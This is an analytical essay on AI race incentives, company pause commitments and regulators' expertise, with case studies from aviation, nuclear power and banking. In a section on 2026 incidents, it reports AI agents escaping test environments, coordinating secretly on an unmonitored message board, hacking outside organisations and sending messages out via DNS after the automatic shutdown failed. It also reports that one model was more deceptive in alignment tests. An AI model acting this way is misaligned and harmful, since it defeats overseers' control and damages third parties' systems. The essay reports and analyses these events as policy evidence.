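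More competitors make this worse. Two companies would race more slowly, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would raise the chance to 81%. Requiring more safety research would help less than expected, because companies would respond by racing faster. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would still be 54%.

Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then calculates how valuable a lead must be to make them do so. The paper does not measure how strongly companies compete. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a racing company's requirement would be about 7 times that of the common rule, rather than 33 times. The common rule leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, and if it could delay progress by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%.

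Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. This is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's result, mainly because Gan's companies choose one speed for the whole period, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of punishment can sustain pacing. Real companies can respond to one another, although an explicit agreement between them might raise antitrust problems.

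### A race in the laboratory

All of this assumes that people respond to incentives roughly as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simple race on people recruited online. The race was developed from a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and more expensive, and only the developer who takes a risk suffers from it.

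Participants played in pairs, each representing a technology company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

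Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

When the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, two players who always choose safe development over nine rounds receive 59 points each, while two who never do can expect about 7 each. But a player who makes one unsafe choice against an opponent who makes none wins the race, faces only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. Each player therefore wants to be slightly less careful than the other.

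The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Both of their main preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a third group, added later with a 10% maximum risk, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

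People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. This was the clearest result, but it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. For someone who had played safe in the previous round and was in an average position in the race, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled their odds of choosing unsafe development.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Falling behind was associated with more unsafe choices mainly when both players had just played safe. Even then, the association was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In the simpler analyses, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

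The experiment also cannot show that competition itself made people reckless, because every participant had a competitor. The setback hurt only the winner, whereas the disasters in the models above hurt everyone. And people playing for a few pounds may not behave like a company's board. The copying fits the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do, but it is weak evidence of how companies would behave if they believed they were risking a catastrophe.

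### Rivals who do not believe in the danger

Some companies and governments may not believe the risks are real. Carlsmith points out that such an actor fits neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt. It will rush whatever others do, and it would not prefer a world in which everyone slowed down. Most of the formal models leave such actors out because the players in them agree about the hazard. The crazy type in *Racing to Ruin* comes closest, since an irrational firm, like one that sees no danger, may refuse to stop.

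Underestimating the danger can be almost as bad as denying it. If one of the two firms in the fixed-prize example believes the hazard is a tenth of its true size, and the other stops after five years, the first will carry on until about year 14. By then the true cumulative risk is 86%, compared with 22% if both had stopped at year five.

It is hard to say how common such actors are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes could not afford to build a frontier model today, so far fewer matter for pacing. But one well-funded developer who doubts the danger would be enough to keep a race going. That developer would not be swayed by rivals stopping, and might see it as a chance to win.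 Better evidence of the danger might be persuasive. Otherwise, somebody would need the authority to make the developer stop.

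## Have AI companies and governments kept to their promises of restraint?

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2023 to stop work on any model that became too dangerous, whatever their rivals did. Both later loosened those promises. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most valuable research twice and shelved a model it had planned to release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), published that September, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Each higher level required stricter precautions against misuse, theft and escape. Anthropic committed to pause development, delay release, or both if it became able to build more powerful models before it could take the matching precautions. In a footnote, it added that it would not treat a catastrophic risk from its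 own models as acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

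It still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
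- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a pause might matter most. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could tell whether it had to pause from its own models and safeguards. Now it also has to know what its competitors are doing, and it admits it will often lack that information.

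Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished.

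Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the dangers by the time it needed their help, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone might also be unable to take the strictest precautions. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

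These are serious reasons, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its footnote shows that it had thought about a race to the bottom. Keeping the promise had also been fairly easy before Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company says it introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and it made the change before reaching the levels at which keeping the promise might have meant stopping. Anthropic no longer wanted to carry out its policy as the time to do so approached, which is the time-consistency problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied.

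Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected that option. The new policy adds some useful obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and its board must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. The public should therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but it has less assurance that the company will ever refuse to take one. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions to the policy by the end of May.

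On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge, The Next Web reported, was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, so they can hardly all have wanted Anthropic to pause. The statement is better evidence that many people distrust the company than that they agree on what it should have done.

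### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The December 2023 version required OpenAI to stop developing a model if its risk after safeguards was still "critical", the level above "high".

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model now counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard is easier than showing that it works, although the framework also requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met these conditions.

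The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, and then say publicly that it was relaxing them. So by 2025 both companies had allowed themselves to loosen their commitments if a rival was less careful.

### The Hugging Face incident

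The break-in that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, was larger than the first accounts suggested. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of AI agents had escaped their test environment and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent here is a running copy of a model that carries out a task by itself. According to Axios, the agents also got into other companies' systems, including those of Modal Labs.

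OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees did not know about. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called keeping track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

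OpenAI therefore lacked some fairly basic knowledge of what its systems were doing. The July attack was only the first to become public. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia. Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### What OpenAI stopped

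Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced these measures on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

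OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The attack was probably the main reason for the two-week pause, because Kahn dates the pause to late July and OpenAI did not reach its judgment about Astra until August 7. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark that the breach had forced it to pause.

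OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, far less than the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading model. The lost research time may have cost much more. The new monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by roughly 20%, and OpenAI must pay for that as long as the monitoring continues.

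The company also isolated its test environments more strictly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. Under the new rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should stop the work.

Many Astra projects stopped until they could meet the new security requirements, but others continued, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, five weeks after its judgment on the Critical threshold. The launch did not necessarily break the framework, which allows development to resume once safeguards are ready, but outsiders had little way to check whether the safeguards were ready.

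On September 20, a different model escaped. While working on a research question in an environment meant to have no internet access, it found it could send messages to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before a person stopped it, although the August rules had allowed only half an hour.

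OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the fix. It also decided to train a replacement for the escaped model from scratch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The company again gave no figure for the cost.

On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is better evidence of restraint than either pause, because OpenAI withheld a nearly finished product over its test results rather than after an accident.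 However, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, only a month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. It described full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards, so the commitment leaves a lot of room for judgment.

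OpenAI may also have had less to lose than usual by being cautious in September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff a voluntary pause with rival companies was possible. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, and pausing research can free chips for paying customers. This is a reason not to assume that every slowdown is a sacrifice, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI paused immediately after the September escape.

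### Why executives changed their minds

After the attack, Altman said on a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the improvement of AI models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would do. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

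Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or do much to deceive people, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks another year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This is the argument from the section on delay that time becomes more valuable as researchers get closer to the danger.

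The argument is also convenient for Amodei, who spent the intervening years building those models. But his change of mind fits what Anthropic had already said. In February it refused to promise to stop alone, and in June, before the attack, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In September, Anthropic adopted only one part of Amodei's plan on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The coordinated limits on speed still depended on its rivals and on governments.

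### Why developers put risks aside

Executives' statements reveal little about how ordinary developers choose what to work on. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents for uses such as customer support. The developers ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order. Each developer then took a risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, possible consequences and the controls against each.

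The developers mostly judged a risk by whether it threatened the agent's performance, put off users, caused failures in live systems or worried clients. Inaccuracy came up in 19 of the 35 interviews, while 8 developers raised the risk of agents breaking the rules set for them. They paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as job losses and invasions of users' privacy. They were also reluctant to adopt a safeguard if it threatened the schedule, reduced the product's value or seemed to be somebody else's responsibility.

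Even motivated developers had a practical problem. Most of the available controls, such as requiring human approval or restricting an agent's tools, reduced the agent's independence, which was much of what customers wanted. Developers also lacked reliable ways to measure whether a control was working, so a team might not be able to tell how much it had reduced a risk, even when the loss of independence was clear.

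IBM's teams were building products rather than training frontier models, and all the participants had already worked on agent risks, so they may have been more attentive than most. They were also describing their priorities to interviewers connected with their employer. Still, the study suggests a reason an accident can change a company's behaviour so quickly. After July, escaping agents were a business problem for OpenAI as well as a danger to other people. The escapes brought a Senate investigation and weeks of damaging news, so containment work no longer had to compete with the product for attention.

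### Governments since 2023

Governments have changed course at least as sharply. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise.

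At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned a series of expert reports, and the United States nominated an adviser for the first one. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists advisers nominated by China and many other countries but none by the United States.

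In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, then signed a milder one in 2025 that relies mainly on disclosure. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, but this July it postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

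The companies' own policies influenced some of the laws that survived. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. But those rules mostly require a developer to have a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and give it wide freedom over the contents. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish separate documents to meet their legal obligations, so a company can drop a voluntary promise to pause without necessarily breaking any law.

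American policy changed again in 2026, after Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios described the Trump administration as jolted into the role of industry gatekeeper. Trump, who had revoked Biden's reporting rule, was now involved in deciding who could use certain models. Like OpenAI, the administration acted after seeing a specific danger.

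### Money for and against regulation

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence governments. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in funding. It wants one national set of rules instead of many state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and twelve days later it dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not.

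Those two decisions are consistent if Anthropic believes that only governments can make restraint work. But its donation was much smaller than the other side's fund. Brockman's support for Leading the Future also makes it harder to take OpenAI's calls for government action at face value. He gave the money personally, and a person can want federal limits while opposing state ones. Still, a group that punishes legislators for passing safety laws may discourage other legislators from trying to pass them.

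Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that industry-funded campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections and that groups favouring safety did well. It also thought that AI was the deciding issue for few voters outside some local races, so the results are only weak evidence of public support for a slowdown.

### Is restraint eroding?

Before the summer of 2026, companies loosened their written promises as those promises came closer to requiring sacrifices, and governments replaced several firm rules with milder ones. But OpenAI also paused twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei called for a slowdown after years of rejecting the idea. The record suggests that restraint is weak until an incident and stronger afterward.

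Restraint is stronger than it was, but it is not yet strong. OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than four weeks and stopped only part of its work, whereas Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. It is also unclear how long the change will last, since the Hugging Face attack happened less than five months ago. Some of OpenAI's new safeguards are now part of its routine and may remain after the alarm fades. But the American pause in funding for risky virus research ended before experts had agreed about the danger.

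Further incidents could renew the alarm, or people could get used to them. OpenAI disclosed so many over the autumn that another minor escape might no longer seem reason enough to stop. Relying on incidents to prompt restraint also works only if the early ones do limited damage, as the Hugging Face attack did.

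## Do regulators keep the expertise to judge what they oversee?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, outsiders had little way to tell whether its safeguards were ready. Checking that is normally a regulator's job. A regulator needs the legal power to see the evidence, but it also needs staff who know the product well enough to notice when the evidence is wrong or incomplete.

### How a regulator falls behind

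Most of the people who understand a new technology work for the companies building it. They see its faults first, and much of what they know isn't in any document an outsider could request. A government can hire some of these people but usually can't match their pay. At Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year. Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

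A regulator with too few experts may let the company do some of the checking itself. This is often sensible, because the company's engineers know the product best and the regulator can save its own engineers for the hardest questions. But the regulator's engineers then do less engineering and spend more time reviewing other people's work. They get worse at spotting mistakes, and some of the best leave for more interesting jobs, which gives the regulator another reason to delegate.

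Long periods without accidents make the decline in regulators' expertise easy to overlook. A legislator can see what safety inspectors cost but not which accidents they prevented, so after ten years without an accident a budget cut looks harmless. A successful slowdown of AI could create the same problem, since having fewer disasters would make it harder to justify paying people to look for the next one.

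### Capture without corruption

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result, and that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted by Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*). A single rule may make or cost a company millions but have little effect on each member of the public, so the company puts far more effort into influencing it.

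An industry can capture its regulator without bribing anyone. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that capture often works through the industry's greater expertise and through people moving between agencies and companies. Suppose an official can't follow a safety calculation and asks the company to explain it. The explanation may be honest but still start from the company's assumptions. After several years of such conversations, the official may see most problems the way the company does. Robert Kehoe's influence over lead policy worked somewhat like this, because officials had few other experts to ask.

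Dickinson, a law professor, thinks capture is a reason not to write special rules for new technologies. He would rely mainly on general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence, and let courts adapt them case by case. It is fair to worry that AI companies would end up drafting detailed AI rules. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, which is too late for a harm that nobody could compensate.

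It is hard to tell a captured regulator from one that lacks knowledge, since both tend to accept what the company tells them. The difference matters because more money for training would help an agency that lacks knowledge but might not change a captured one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

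The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX in March 2017. The agency has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for more than fifty years, and in 2005 it set up a programme that expanded what they could approve. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office with 24 engineers, only six of them senior, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf, or more than 60 for each engineer.

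The FAA meant to hand over well-understood, low-risk work and keep its own experts for anything new or dangerous, but it depended on Boeing to tell it which parts were new or dangerous. According to the committee's preliminary findings, quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

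The House investigators blamed regulatory capture, and some of their evidence supports this. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA said they had felt "undue pressure". FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in ways that suited Boeing, including over the MAX's rudder cables. But part of the failure was that the FAA lacked information. Some Boeing representatives raised safety concerns inside the company but never passed them on to the FAA, because no rule required them to. The OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which still let MCAS through.

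The FAA had received warnings. In 2011 the OIG reported that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers for their new duties. In 2015 it found that their oversight often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors. A month before the FAA certified the MAX, its staff unions objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. But American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the committee thought this record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still telling foreign regulators that there had been "one fatality in 10 years".

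Democratic staff wrote the House account. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical of the FAA and judged its certification system effective. The same system of delegation had also helped produce that safety record. The case is weak evidence against delegation itself, but better evidence that a regulator has to be able to check the work it delegates and decide for itself which work is too important to delegate.

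The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more say over which company employees could act for it. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, but the OIG still lists two as open, including one on how to assess new technology in an old aircraft design, the problem MCAS posed.

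In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The FAA limited production and sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* describes a later audit that found the agency still had weaknesses in identifying and resolving production problems. So five years of reform had improved the rules for approving designs but had not fixed the FAA's oversight of how Boeing built its planes.

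### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry did better after its own major failure. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

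The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had recently begun stationing inspectors at reactors full time, and after the accident it extended the practice to every site. These resident inspectors can walk into the control room, read maintenance records and watch repairs without waiting for the company to send a report. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its budget, though Congress decides how much it can spend.

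The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect plants and spread good practice. Its teams include experienced staff from other power companies, who can recognize a badly run plant. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that commentators have found INPO very effective, and that it once had a utility's two top executives removed by showing the utility's board and the NRC warnings that the executives had ignored.

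Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the constant threat of tougher regulation, and the companies' shared dependence on fragile public trust. The companies also share financial liability, because American law makes every other reactor owner contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance will cover. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO, so a company that dislikes an inspection cannot easily leave.

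American reactors became much more reliable between 1980 and 2000. A typical reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year, triggered because something had gone wrong, to less than one. Regulators, INPO and the companies all changed their practices during those years, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

Inspectors still missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the coolant. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and INPO's teams had visited it. The NRC had also let the company postpone the shutdown in which workers found the hole. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the company's finances had strongly influenced that decision.

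Trout wants a similar system for AI. Developers would be liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and would have to carry insurance. Nuclear insurers also had too few past disasters to base prices on, so they employed engineers to study how a reactor might fail. AI insurers could do the same, which would create a group of experts who work for neither the developers nor the government. Trout does not claim that insurers could replace regulators.

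An INPO for AI would probably be harder to build. American power companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by teaching each other how to avoid accidents. AI companies compete for the same customers and treat many of their methods as secrets.

### Supervisors inside banks

Bank supervisors have even more experience working inside the companies they oversee. At the largest American banks, teams of government examiners have permanent offices, attend meetings and read internal risk reports. They can catch problems that would never appear in published accounts, but they have a lot of material to review and depend on bank staff to explain much of it.

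In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made by its London office, although one regulator alone had about 65 examiners working at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had not told the regulator about the trades for years, and that examiners had failed to follow up when the bank's own reports showed it was breaking its risk limits. The examiners had access to the warning signs but did not recognise their importance.

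Examiners can also come to identify with the bank. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff told him that examiners deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. One said that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies, as some proposals recommend, would face the same pressures.

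Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for a different reason. Federal Reserve supervisors missed some of its weaknesses but found many others. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed supervisors for not forcing the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. It said a policy change had made them gather more evidence before acting.

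These failures don't show that supervision achieves little, because nobody investigates the disasters that supervisors prevent. Better evidence comes from 1983, when a regulator of savings and loan associations moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas and most of the office's supervisory staff left rather than move. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche later found that the associations it oversaw took much greater risks while supervision was reduced. The move was unrelated to how those associations had been behaving, so the loss of staff is more likely to have been the cause.

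### Who can evaluate AI for the public?

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest public bodies that test frontier models. The New York Times put its staff at roughly 100 in May, and the institute reports more than 100 technical staff. They come from intelligence agencies, universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google. The government has backed the institute with £360 million since 2023.

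Some of the institute's staff attack models to see whether they can get past the safeguards, and they have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. They got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

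The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulatory power. It does not receive information about how companies train their models, and if it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the developer but cannot order a delay. Staff say companies do fix the problems the institute reports. Still, it depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason not to offend them, and it shares some of its findings only with those companies and certain government agencies. There is no evidence that it has softened its conclusions, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

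Testing may also become more expensive. The institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cybersecurity (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails to break into a network with a small amount of computing power may succeed with much more. An evaluator with a fixed budget could therefore fall behind even if it keeps all its staff.

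The American counterpart is much smaller. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. IFP, a think tank, puts the American budget at $15 million. Either amount is a small fraction of the cost of developing one leading model.

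Officials in both Congress and the White House have said the center could use more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), but ten months later it was still receiving $10 million.

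The center has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of the center's parent agency was still running it as a second job. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Some people told ABC News that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry or the administration.

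In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. This slightly overstates the change, because NIST, the center's parent agency, lists recent guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training, a draft on evaluation methods, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But the public was learning less about the American models that most worry the signatories of the July statement.

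NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) relies on voluntary agreements with AI developers, and its official duties are in tension. NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government. The center evaluates American models for threats to national security, but it is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress split it up in 1974, creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because critics thought it favored promotion over regulation.

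### What makes expertise last?

These cases give only rough guidance, because they are few and most are famous because something went wrong. Steady funding seems to matter a good deal. The NRC collects fees even in years without accidents, whereas an evaluator that depends on political concern may lose its money when the concern fades. Even with fees, a president or Congress can still cut the agency's staff or change its priorities.

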